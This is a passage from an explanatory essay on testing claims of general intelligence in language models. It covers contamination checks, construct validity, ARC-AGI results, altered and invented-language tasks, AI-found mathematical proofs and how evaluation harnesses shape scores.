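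Testers can also check less directly whether a model has been trained on the test questions. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) mentions that benchmark authors can publish a unique string of characters with their questions. Developers can use the string to filter those pages out of the training data, and a model that reproduces it was probably trained on them. Testers can also check whether a model's loss on test items is suspiciously low, but *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) cites evaluations that found such signals weak in modern models. According to *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), reinforcement learning from human feedback can erase these signals. The paper also says that training on altered copies of test items can raise scores almost as much as training on clean data from the same domain.

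All these methods can find contamination, but none can show that a model is free of it. Showing that would require searching the training data for the test items, including paraphrases and translations, and the developers of the leading closed models don't disclose their training data. Outsiders can't easily run the continuation test on these models either, because it needs a base model that will keep writing past its answer. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) concludes that the truthful entry for contamination in such models is often "unknown".

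Keeping test questions secret helps, but a model may still answer them without the intended reasoning. A secret genetics test may draw on published case reports in the model's training data. A forecasting question may concern something that happened before the model's training ended. New questions may follow a pattern so familiar that the model can answer from the pattern alone, which is why some researchers design tests specifically to be novel. An agent with web access may find the answers online during the test. When Angulo and colleagues audited 41 documents that reported or discussed evaluations, none addressed all of these possibilities.

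### Construct validity

Even a test free of contamination may not measure the property it is said to measure. The degree to which it does is called its construct validity. A tester can check a typing exam by watching someone type, but nobody can directly observe anxiety or reasoning ability to check a test of either.

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, proposed checking tests of a psychological property against a "nomological network", a set of expected relations between the property, other properties and things people can observe. In one example, test scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they failed an exam (1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation). The test might measure proneness to anxiety, but it might also measure academic ambition.

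Suppose a test might measure either anxiety or ambition. If it measures anxiety, high scorers should also seem tense to people who know them and think less well under painful electric shocks. In the example they do, with correlations of 0.45 and 0.55. If it measures ambition, the scores should be related to social class and career aims, but they aren't. No single correlation identifies what the test measures, but the two explanations predict different patterns, and the results fit the one predicted by anxiety.

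Cronbach and Meehl argue that if coaching improves a pupil's schoolwork along with the test score, the test still measures intellectual ability, but if it improves only the score, the test is a poor measure of that ability. Similarly, when new training raises a language model's score on a programming benchmark, testers can check whether the model also repairs more faults in real software.

This method works only if people agree on the network. In Cronbach and Meehl's example, one person takes aggressiveness to mean open assault, and another takes it to include suppressed hostility. The same evidence can convince the second person that a test measures aggressiveness and the first that it doesn't. Ruth and Piet would have the same problem with any test of AGI until they agreed on whether an AGI has to keep what it learns.

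Many benchmarks for language models have no such foundation. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 benchmark papers from leading conferences. They found that:

- 78.2 per cent defined the property they were testing, but 47.8 per cent of those definitions were contested. Only about 41 per cent of all the benchmarks therefore had a widely agreed definition.
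- 53.4 per cent gave evidence that the benchmark measured that property.
- 32.4 per cent compared models with a human baseline.
- 16.0 per cent used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results.

The review covers papers up to 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper, so these figures may not hold for the tests that companies reported when they launched models in 2026. GSM8K is still a clear example of the problem. Bean and colleagues regard it as a generally valid test of school mathematics, though contamination has probably raised its scores. Its problems also require reading comprehension, and the score alone is not enough to support the step from "solves school mathematics problems" to "reasons logically".

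Freiesleben (2026) argues in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* that researchers should write out the network before building a benchmark. He would begin a reasoning benchmark with an established theory of human abilities. Researchers would test models on separate tasks, such as completing sequences and drawing logical conclusions, then combine the scores and check them against the theory. For instance, reasoning scores should rise and fall with working memory but not with emotional intelligence.

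The psychologist Denny Borsboom sets a stricter standard, requiring that the property exist and cause the scores. Freiesleben thinks this is too strict for research on language models, since nobody has found a part of a model that corresponds to reasoning in general. He acknowledges that some results are hard to interpret under his own approach. If a model scores very high on reasoning and very low on working memory, the benchmark may be bad, or the human theory may not apply to machines. Sceptics will prefer the first explanation and admirers the second. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmark first, which is sensible while benchmarks are so loosely built. The two sides should agree on this before they see the scores.

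Testers can check some claims without a network. For example, they can test whether an agent can do a firm's bookkeeping by giving it a fair sample of that work. They need a network when the claim is about something more general, such as reasoning or intelligence, which no agreed list of tasks covers.

### Mossel's argument that the claims can't be refuted

Karl Popper held that a scientific claim must be falsifiable. In *The Refutability Gap*, the mathematician Elchanan Mossel (2026) argues that recent reports of language models discovering new science or having human-level intelligence don't meet this standard, because the companies disclose too little. Computer-checked proofs that have appeared since, such as OpenAI's on the Navier–Stokes problem, answer some of his points better than others.

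Mossel first argues that nobody outside the company can search the training data, so a supposed discovery may be something the model had read. This is a serious worry for obscure problems, but for Navier–Stokes it would mean that a complete proof already existed in writing and that the specialists looking for one had missed it, which is very unlikely. The training text must have contained many of the relevant techniques, though, so the proof is much stronger evidence against the model having looked up the answer than against its having skilfully recombined known techniques. Mossel adds that a source might be in another language or formulation and hard to find even with full access. But then searching the data couldn't rule out that the model had read the result, and the objection would be as hard to refute as the claim it is meant to challenge.

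He also objects that companies keep changing their models, so nobody can repeat an experiment. Jones and Bergen had this problem when they had to use GPT-5 for their 15-minute test because OpenAI had retired GPT-4.5. Anyone can rerun the checker on a formal proof years later, but that repeats only the verification. Outsiders still can't repeat the discovery, especially when the model that made it was never released.

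The objection about missing transcripts still holds. Companies seldom publish the full exchange between the researchers and the model, and a proof checker accepts a correct proof regardless of who had the main idea. Showing that the model found the proof by itself requires a record of what people told it.

Mossel's last point is that reports leave out failed attempts and what the same researchers could have done without AI. The missing failures don't weaken the claim that a model once found a proof, because a proof is equally valid if it came after a thousand failures. But they matter a great deal for a claim about capability, which needs a success rate. Mossel discusses a better design, in which Google DeepMind and the mathematician Terence Tao tried the AI system AlphaEvolve on 67 research problems chosen in advance. He praises the choice of problems and the time limit, but criticises the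 study for not reporting the full history of prompts and failures or the total computing cost. When mathematicians have failed to solve a problem for decades, their failure partly shows what researchers could have done without AI.

Mossel's criticisms of disclosure are mostly sound, but they don't show that the claims are impossible to refute. A missing transcript makes a claim harder to check, but some results could still contradict it. If a company says that a model can prove new theorems of a certain kind, repeated failures on such theorems would count against the claim. One of Mossel's own examples shows how this can work. In 2023, researchers announced that the AI system GNoME had found 2.2 million new crystal structures. Experts then examined the crystals and showed that many were unstable or trivial variations of known compounds.

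Mossel would require developers to publish the training code, the full searchable training data, the model and the transcripts. Transcripts and a stable copy of the model would help testers most. Testers don't need the training data if they have problems that no one had solved or published when training ended.

### A checklist for choosing a test

1. Write down what each side thinks the probability of a pass would be for a general reasoner and for a skilled imitator. Do this before anyone runs the test.
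2. Calculate the likelihood ratio. If it is below 3, a pass can't move even odds beyond 75 per cent, so look for a better test.
3. Calculate what a failure would do to belief as well. A test may be useful only for ruling a system out.
4. Compare the date when the model's training ended with the dates of the questions, their sources and the events they concern. If the developer won't disclose what the model trained on, record contamination as "unknown".
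5. Recalculate the score for several plausible shares of memorised questions, and don't rely on the test if the conclusion changes.
6. List the other skills that the test requires, such as reading long instructions or using a strict answer format, and test those separately.
7. Name one other result that should accompany a high score if the test measures what it is supposed to, and one that should be unrelated to it.
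8. Record the exact version of the model, the full transcripts and every attempt, including the failures.

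## Test on problems the system has not met

To stop a model from relying on memorised answers, testers can invent new puzzles, alter old problems, make up a language or use questions that nobody has answered. None of these methods is completely reliable, because developers can train a model on similar problems without having seen the ones in the test.

### New puzzles

François Chollet published the first ARC-AGI puzzles in 2019, along with his definition of intelligence as efficient learning. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, usually three. The same rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the test taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In one published puzzle, the first grid has green lines on a black background. In the second, every black patch that the green lines completely enclose has turned yellow, while the other black areas stay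 black.

Every puzzle follows a different rule, so memorising rules doesn't help. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) explains that the puzzles require no language or facts about the world, only ideas that children usually have by age four, such as objects and small numbers. Two people who tried the private puzzles scored 97 and 98 per cent.

Language models did badly on the puzzles for years. GPT-3 solved none in 2020, and GPT-4o solved about 5 per cent in 2024. In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, scored 75.7 per cent, or 87.5 per cent with far more computing. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, released a harder version 2 in 2025. In its review of that year's competition, ARC Prize (2025) reported that the best commercial model it had verified, Anthropic's Opus 4.5, scored 37.6 per cent on version 2.

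In 2026, version 3 replaced the grids with 135 handmade games without instructions. In the game cd82, the player sees a container and, in the top left corner, a small picture. One button turns the container and another dips it in paint. The player has to discover that the aim is to copy the picture by turning the container the right way before dipping it, and then use this on the next level.

In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 per cent on these games and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored 0.18 per cent. ARC Prize reviewed 160 recorded attempts for *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. In the game cd82, Opus worked out what both buttons did within six moves but never combined them into a plan. GPT-5.5 mistook the same game for a sand simulation, and a game about combinations of keys for Breakout. In a third game, Opus cleared the first level in 37 moves because its wrong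 explanation, that a click teleported its character, happened to work. Opus kept clicking on the second level, which required it to push shapes into matching outlines.

Context-directed extrapolation predicts these mistakes. A surface resemblance to a familiar game led the model to extend the wrong pattern. However, ARC Prize's *Results* shows that the leading models had stopped failing within months.

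| Model | Date in 2026 | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | July | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.78% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 | September | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| Inkling 2 Small | November | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| GPT-6.2 | November | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

Thinking Machines' model Inkling 2 Small solved nearly every grid in version 1 but almost none of the games in version 3. GPT-5.6 did even better on the grids but only slightly better on the games. Being able to infer a rule from finished examples is evidently not enough to discover one by trial and error. Poor record-keeping over hundreds of moves might explain the gap as well as poor reasoning would, but in either case the high grid scores didn't carry over to the games.

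High scores on the grids are also weaker evidence of generality than they seem. Chollet and colleagues describe the Tiny Recursive Model, a network with only 7 million weights that solved 45 per cent of version 1 and 8 per cent of version 2. Another network, with 76,000 weights and no pretraining, started from scratch on each puzzle and still solved 20 per cent of version 1. Neither can hold a conversation, so a system can solve nearly half of version 1 without being general in any ordinary sense.

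Preparation may explain part of the rest. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, it sent the grids as bare numbers and mentioned neither ARC nor colours. The model still used "green" for 3 and "magenta" for 6 in its written reasoning. Those are ARC's colours for those numbers, so the model had evidently seen a good deal of ARC material. ARC Prize concluded that keeping questions secret no longer protects a test if the public ones are similar enough, but it couldn't tell whether developers had exploited this on purpose.

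The same suspicion applies to the games. ARC Prize has published some of them, and a developer could build thousands more in the same style and train a model to explore them. Such training could explain a rise from 8 per cent to almost 100 in under two months, but so could a real improvement in learning.

Some of Astra's behaviour is harder to attribute to practice. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model invented a compact notation as it played to record where things were, how they interacted and which part to extend or shorten next. It also needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. The score itself depends on the harness, since Astra got 62.7 per cent with a simpler one. Before the launch of version 3, ARC Prize had predicted that machines would need more exploration than people even once they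 could win, and that prediction failed. However, practice could also explain some of the saved moves, because a player who has practised on a thousand similar games knows their usual tricks.

ARC Prize doesn't call Astra AGI, and points out that its own games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the world. Changing the format would help separate learning from preparation. Testers could use games that involve chance, or in which the player has to guess what other players want. If Astra learns generally, it should still do about as well as people. If it depends on preparation, its score should drop sharply and recover only after OpenAI has had time to train on the new kind of game. GPT-5.6 faced this kind of change when the test moved from grids to games, and its score fell from 92.5 per cent to 7.78 per cent.

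### Altered problems

Changing an old problem is easier than inventing a new one. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple took 100 problems from the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K, replaced the names and numbers with blanks, and filled them in 50 ways. A model that had memorised the answers should fail on new numbers. Most models scored somewhat lower, though the best models' scores hardly changed.

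Mirzadeh and colleagues then added true but irrelevant remarks to the problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice as many on Sunday as on Friday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but some models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Remarks like this reduced accuracy by up to 65 per cent, and the researchers concluded that the models were copying steps of reasoning from their training data.

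The drop was good evidence that those models took a shortcut. School problems rarely contain a number that doesn't matter, so "use every number" is usually a safe rule. But children learn the same rule from the same kind of exercise, and the researchers didn't test people on the altered problems. The drop therefore doesn't show that general reasoners would have avoided the shortcut.

Apple's next study, *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), caused a much bigger argument. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues used puzzles that they could make harder step by step. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. A tower of n discs takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved small towers, but their accuracy fell to zero as the researchers added discs, even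 when the prompt included the method for solving the puzzle. Many readers took this as proof that reasoning models don't reason.

Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. The models had to write out every move, and 15 discs need 32,767 moves. Even at five tokens per move, that is about 164,000 tokens, and the study allowed 64,000. When Lawsen asked for a short program to print the moves instead, several models wrote one that worked for 15 discs. Lawsen also found that the models had been marked as failing some river-crossing puzzles that had no solution.

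Lawsen is right about 15 discs, but the output limit doesn't explain failures at ten. Ten discs need 1,023 moves, or about 5,000 tokens at the same rate. Small slips are a better explanation. A solver that understands the puzzle perfectly and writes each move correctly 99.9 per cent of the time will get all 1,023 moves right in only 36 per cent of attempts, and it has practically no chance with 15 discs. The test therefore measured reliability over long lists at least as much as reasoning. A fairer version would score the method and the execution separately.

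Neither study included a model from 2026, and newer models do much better at tasks that defeated older ones. djbinder (2026) recalls in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* that only a few years ago people mocked leading models because they couldn't reliably multiply. More recently, the programmer Simon Willison gave a model 169 long multiplications, with one attempt at each, and it got 167 right. In its written working, the model added 13-digit numbers column by column, carried the digits, and started again when something looked wrong. Long sequences are no longer an obvious barrier either. At frame 708 of one ARC-AGI-3 game, Astra was still correctly noting its character's position and what the character was carrying.

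Multiplication problems test whether a model can handle new numbers, but not whether it can handle irrelevant remarks. Developers can also generate millions of altered problems, check the answers automatically and train on them. A model that now ignores the small kiwis may have learned to work out which details matter, or only that test problems contain useless remarks. Testers can find out which by making a change that such problems don't yet include. For instance, they could make the remark about size matter in half of the problems by adding that the buyer refuses small fruit. Neither using every number nor ignoring every odd remark would then work on the whole set.

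### Invented languages

An altered problem still consists of familiar sentences, which may guide a model to the answer. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) designed tasks in which only continuing familiar patterns would usually produce wrong answers. They described fictional languages with features that are rare or unknown in real ones, and asked models to write in those languages without giving them any examples. They collected 50 outputs per task from GPT-4o, OLMo-2, a base version of Llama 3, and Alibaba's Qwen3 with and without written reasoning.

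One group of tasks addressed the objection that models just echo odd strings from the prompt. Two prompts contained the same list of letter pairs that are rare in English, such as "qw". The first asked for an ordinary English story, and the second for a story in a language built from those pairs. The rare pairs made up 0.2 per cent of all letter pairs in GPT-4o's median English story and 57 per cent in its median story in the new language. Since both prompts contained the list, echoing can't explain the difference. Llama, the only base model, showed no reliable difference between the two prompts.

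In another task, the models had to add a second, irrelevant verb to every verb and mark it with the ending "-qw". When the prompt also required the added verb to be unrelated in meaning, all five models chose less closely related verbs but marked fewer verbs correctly.

The translation tasks were the hardest, and the researchers could compare the results with an answer key. In the easier task, which had about 15 rules, "-qw" marked the past tense in the first language and the future in the second, so copying the ending would turn the past tense into the future. All five systems came closer to the key than random strings did. That is a low standard, because a system that copied endings into the wrong places would also beat random strings.

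The harder translation task, dan-1, closes this loophole. It has about 17 rules, and the right answer shares no characters with the prompt. For example, "two" in the prompt becomes "2" in the answer, and punctuation marks take on new functions. Most of the systems failed badly. The median similarity to the answer key, where 1 is a perfect match, was 0.65 for Qwen with written reasoning, 0.06 for GPT-4o, and zero for OLMo and Llama.

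Qwen sometimes produced a perfect translation. The surface-statistics hypothesis does not explain this well, because so many of the rules work against familiar patterns. Qwen is also unlikely to have memorized the translations, since the researchers searched eight large training collections for 19 telltale strings from the prompts and answers and found only one of them, in unrelated texts. A perfect translation also looks like applying knowledge to a new case, which Bonial and colleagues said language models cannot do.

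Zimmerman and colleagues go too far when they say that their results refute the strong parrot view even for base models. Llama failed to tell the two story prompts apart and did no better than random strings on dan-1, so the case that it is more than a parrot rests mainly on the verbs. Anyone who argues that pretraining produces a parrot, and that instruction training and written reasoning add something else, gives up the claim that the assistants people use in 2026 are parrots, because those assistants have had the later training.

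The results fall well short of general reasoning, as the researchers accept. Performance collapsed when the symbols became less familiar, although the rules were similar, which is more consistent with extrapolation from training than with a general ability to follow rules. Most people would also struggle to write in digits and punctuation marks, so a human baseline would show how much of the collapse is specific to machines. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so its failure on dan-1 does not show how Astra would perform.

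### Open problems

Open problems have no published answer to memorise, but that also makes attempts harder to mark. Epoch AI's *Open Problems* avoids this difficulty by choosing questions whose answers a program can check. One asks for a Hadamard matrix of order 668, which is a 668-by-668 grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their places. A computer can quickly compare all 222,778 pairs of rows in a proposed answer. For proofs, mathematicians use Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

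Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'* reports that OpenAI used about 10,000 agents to work on the Navier–Stokes equations in September 2026. Some began with the Euler equations, a simpler case without friction inside the fluid. After about 50 hours, they had found solutions that "blow up", meaning that a quantity such as speed becomes infinite. After 88 hours, the agents had proved that such solutions also exist for Navier–Stokes when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. They had produced about 130 billion tokens, and OpenAI said a similar effort would cost a customer 15 million dollars.

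On 20 November, the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge published a stronger result that needs no outside force. On the same day, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude. Several independent checkers confirmed the proof, which is 17 million lines of Lean according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

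OpenAI's mass release of results in October is a better guide to how often a system fails than famous successes are, because the company disclosed how many problems its model had tried. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that the model worked on 4,000 open problems and that OpenAI published results on 372 of them. It had fully solved 63 per cent of the 372, or about 6 per cent of the 4,000. The 6 per cent rate is better than it sounds, because specialists had left these problems unsolved. The average result took about three hours of ordinary computing, so most didn't need anything like 10,000 agents. OpenAI has since withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14.

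djbinder's count covers the whole field and ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were solved in the six months to early December 2026, more than in the years from 1992 to 2025 combined, when the most in a single year was four. Counterexamples, which a fast search can turn up without much insight, made up only a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of the human results of the past decade. Leech and colleagues found the same share for AI, 21 per cent, in the October release.

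A valid proof can prove the wrong statement if someone has mistranslated the problem into Lean. Left to Solve, a website where volunteers set their AI agents to work on open problems, had 2,616 solutions from those agents within days of its launch in November. Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend* reports that some were valid proofs of wrongly stated problems, and that many others concerned minor questions about sequences of whole numbers. The risk of mistranslation is smaller when the formal statement is short. One of OpenAI's October results excludes a quarter of the region where a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis could have been. Its formal statement is nine lines long, so a specialist can easily compare it with the original.

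The best rival explanation is recombination. Noahpinion's *The end of the age of heroes* sets out the view that a model can read the entire literature and combine existing insights, but can't make a truly new leap. Some of the evidence fits this view, since the paper behind that nine-line statement, according to Leech and colleagues, describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. But the mathematician Frank Calegari wrote that nobody had imagined anyone would prove such a result without also proving the Riemann hypothesis.

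Other experts see more originality. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, credits all 372 papers with clever new ideas. In Globes' *Approaching super-intelligence*, the computer scientist Amnon Shashua says no human would have thought of the tools Claude used to settle a famous problem about the limits of computation. Shashua runs an AI company that also works on mathematics, so he has a stake in the answer, but specialists can check his claim by reading the proof.

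The recombination view excludes too little. Understanding AI quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who said in March 2026 that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would probably require either a new type of mathematics or a link between areas that nobody had connected. A new link is also a recombination, and much of the human mathematics that people admire consists of such links. Anyone who says that models "only recombine" needs to specify, before the next proof appears, what would count as more than recombination.

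### New results and new methods

The dispute over credit for Navier–Stokes shows how hard it is to find out where a method came from. Buckmaster, at New York University, and Alpöge, at Anthropic, had spent about a year on a private project about blowup, building on a method developed by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's breakthrough solution for the elusive Navier-Stokes problem overshadowed by plagiarism controversy* (2026) reports that by 15 August they had results for the Euler equations with a smooth outside force. On 6 September, OpenAI told Buckmaster that its model had proved blowup for Navier–Stokes, also with a smooth force. Buckmaster says he knew of almost nobody else taking this route.

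The pair had used Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, throughout the project. The Insider's *«Зачем вам разрушать карьеру?»* reports that they had put all their drafts into it. OpenAI trains on material from individual accounts unless the user opts out, according to Clubic's *OpenAI accusé d’avoir doublé des chercheurs sur un problème mathématique hors norme*. OpenAI denies having looked at the pair's work and says that Buckmaster's prompts from the preceding two months could not have influenced the model. It thinks it unlikely that anonymised data from their use of its products helped improve its models, but says it can't rule this out. Buckmaster doesn't accuse the company of theft and says he doesn't know whether it used his data.

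None of this casts doubt on whether the result is new, since specialists can search for a theorem's exact statement. It is harder to check whether the method is new, because a method has no exact statement. Two proofs can share their main idea without sharing a line, so a search of the training data for matching text could miss the method's source.

People can also pass an idea to a model that has not read about it. According to Buckmaster, OpenAI began its work after hearing that he and Alpöge had made progress, and its staff first gave the model easier problems, including some about the Euler equations. Knowing that a route is promising helps a great deal because it saves trying the others. Only the transcripts that Mossel asks for could show whether the model chose the route by itself. Just ten of the October results came with their prompts.

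The proof alone therefore doesn't establish whether the model devised the approach or used one that people had already found. To find out, a tester should freeze the model, then give it a problem formulated after the freeze, with no hints about where to start.

### What mathematics leaves untested

Mathematics suits current models unusually well. Chollet and colleagues argued in January 2026 that reasoning models can reliably automate a field if their training text covers it well and something can check the answers. Mathematics meets both conditions, but much other work doesn't. A manager may wait a year to learn whether a decision was right, and a novelist may never learn. Understanding AI raises the possibility that models will solve the hardest mathematical problems but struggle to plan a wedding.

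Physics is a useful comparison because it uses a lot of mathematics but relies on experiments to choose between theories. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* mentions an OpenAI researcher who used 400 million tokens without getting a realistic quantum theory of gravity. Physicists have also failed to find one for decades, so this failure is weak evidence about the limits of AI. Even if a model did produce a convincing theory, someone would have to test it by experiment, and designing experiments takes a skill that proving theorems doesn't.

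People also chose the problems, so solving them tests only part of what mathematicians call "taste", a sense of which questions are worth asking and which techniques might answer them. In Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, many of the mathematicians interviewed objected that solving open problems is only one of their field's aims. Peter Woit of Columbia University, in the blog post *Slopocalypse*, calls solving such problems a proxy for new understanding. Testers could examine taste more directly by mixing a model's conjectures with human ones, hiding who wrote them, and checking after a year or two which ones specialists had chosen to work on.

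## Set the conditions of the test and the human comparison

In 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3, 38.3 and 95.35 per cent on the same 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games, with the same weights but a different harness each time. A score therefore depends on the model, the harness, the budget and the human comparison, so testers should fix all four before they run the test.

### What each harness discards

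ARC Prize's Standard harness treats every company's models alike. On each turn, it sends the model the current grid as text. The model reasons privately, then writes a visible reply that ends with a move. The harness makes the move, deletes the private reasoning, and adds the reply and the new grid to a history that the model receives on the next turn. Once the history passes 175,000 characters, the harness deletes the oldest messages. A grid has 64 × 64 = 4,096 cells, so the history holds at most 42 grids, but some games last hundreds of moves. The model can keep notes in its replies, as the prompt suggests, but the harness eventually deletes those notes too unless the model keeps copying them into new replies.

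The Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features that each company built for its own models. It lets the model see its private reasoning from earlier turns, and summarises old messages instead of deleting them. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that turning on both features raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. The model also wrote only a sixth as many tokens, because it no longer had to work out the game again before every move.

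OpenAI changed both features at once. In *When the harness decides success*, Lencevicius (2026) changed one component at a time while testing Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on four games.

| Harness | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Standard: deletes old messages, invites notes | 9 |
| Summarises old messages, invites notes | 63 |
| Summarises old messages, doesn't invite notes | 36 |
| Provider Adapter: summarises and keeps private reasoning, doesn't invite notes | 72 |

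Summaries combined with notes closed 86 per cent of the gap between the two harnesses, without any of the model's private reasoning. These figures are rough because each comes from a single counted run per game, and two runs of the Standard harness on one of the games scored 58 and 18. Lencevicius also picked games on which the gap was already known to be large.

### Astra's scores, effort and cost

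ARC Prize ran Astra in both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it replies. It tested the model on the 55 semi-private games, which ARC Prize doesn't publish but has to send to the companies' servers during a test.

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost (dollars, rounded) | Adapter cost (dollars, rounded) |
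|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 26,100 | 17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 37,300 | 18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 40,700 | 18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 48,100 | 19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 38,200 | 21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 49,800 | 23,500 |

The harness affected Astra's score more than the effort setting did. Even with effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7 per cent in the Provider Adapter, 34 percentage points above its best result in the Standard harness. At that setting there should be little or no private reasoning to keep, so the summaries, or some other difference between the harnesses, probably explain most of the gain. This fits Lencevicius's result for Gemini.

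In the Standard harness, Astra did better with no private reasoning than with a little. A model that can't reason privately may reason in its visible reply instead, which the harness keeps. The difference could also be chance, since ARC Prize doesn't average over repeated runs.

Maximum effort was the cheapest setting in both harnesses, probably because a model that understands a game sooner needs fewer moves. Even so, all twelve runs cost more than the 10,000 dollars per run that ARC Prize's current testing policy allows, so enforcing that cap would have meant stopping every run early. The run that scored 99.9 per cent cost about 342 dollars per game, while a human tester cost about 13 dollars per game before bonuses.

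Many reports of the launch compared Astra's 99.9 per cent on the semi-private games with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, although Astra's score came from the Provider Adapter and Sol's from the Standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that its own coverage made this comparison. Astra scored 62.7 per cent in the Standard harness, which is still an enormous rise for two models released less than two months apart.

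The choice of harness can change which model comes first. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads in the Standard harness with 81.2 per cent, against 70.3 for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. On ARC Prize's main list of results, GPT-6.2 scores 100 per cent and Fable 5.2 scores 97.72.

### The case for each harness

ARC Prize wants to test every model under the same minimal conditions, so that differences in score come from the models. It also thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. Its technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), warns that a harness can contain its builders' ingenuity. On a variant of one game, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored zero without a special harness and 97.1 per cent with one from Duke University. On another game, it scored zero with and without the harness, which had supplied a strategy that helped only in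 the first of the two games.

OpenAI replies that it trains its models to use their earlier reasoning and runs them that way in ChatGPT and Codex, so the Standard harness tests a setup that its products don't use. The evidence from Duke is weak evidence against this reply, because keeping reasoning and summarising a long history are useful in almost any long task and give no hints about puzzles. The Standard harness may also not have been equally fair to every company. The Decoder describes a dispute over whether the harness relied on an older type of connection that lacked features available for Claude.

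Comparison with people doesn't settle which harness to use. A person remembers their own thoughts from one move to the next, which is a reason to use the Provider Adapter. But the human testers had no scratch pad, and even the Standard harness lets a model recall 40 grids cell by cell, which no person can do.

Which setup is better depends on the claim being tested. The Provider Adapter is the fairer test of Brockman's "real AI", since he doesn't mind how a system stores what it learns. The Standard harness is better for testing the claim that a model can manage its own memory using only plain text. ARC Prize now reports both.

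### Competence and performance

The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, what someone knows, from performance, what they do when they use that knowledge. An English speaker who accidentally says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim". Firestone (2020) argues in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* that people who compare humans with machines should make the same distinction.

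Psychologists who study infants and animals remove obstacles that might hide a competence. Babies may drop their toys because they have poor control of their hands, not because they know nothing about gravity. When researchers showed them puppet shows, the babies stared longer at objects that floated without support, so they did expect things to fall. Chimpanzees can't pronounce English, so researchers taught sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which suggests that he lacked the competence and not just the right vocal tract.

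Lencevicius ran a similar check on GPT-6 Luna, a cheap OpenAI model. The model saw a fact early in a task and later had to pick it out of ten options. When the harness kept the full history, the model was right in all 200 attempts. When the harness deleted the early messages, the model was right in 15, about as many as guessing would give. When the model could look the fact up again, it did so and got all 200 right. The low score therefore reflects the harness's deletions rather than the model's ability to use the fact.

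GPT-5.6 Sol's results on the games are harder to interpret. Restoring its memory nearly tripled its score, so the test conditions caused part of its failure, including part of its apparent collapse when the test moved from grids to games. But it still missed most of the available points, just as Nim still failed at grammar.

The score of 95.35 per cent shows the opposite risk, that a success may come from the scaffolding. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a harness that has the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happens in the game, and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol could evidently carry out those steps, but people chose the method. The researchers also used a higher effort setting to rerun every game on which the model scored below 80 and kept the better score, whereas human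 testers got only one attempt.

Burnell and colleagues say that crediting a model with its harness's abilities is like deciding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. They still recommend testing the whole system, provided the human comparison group gets the same tools, because people use the system as a whole and companies often don't disclose its parts. They also note that a tool can change what a test measures. For example, a history quiz measures search skills instead of memory if the system can look up the answers.

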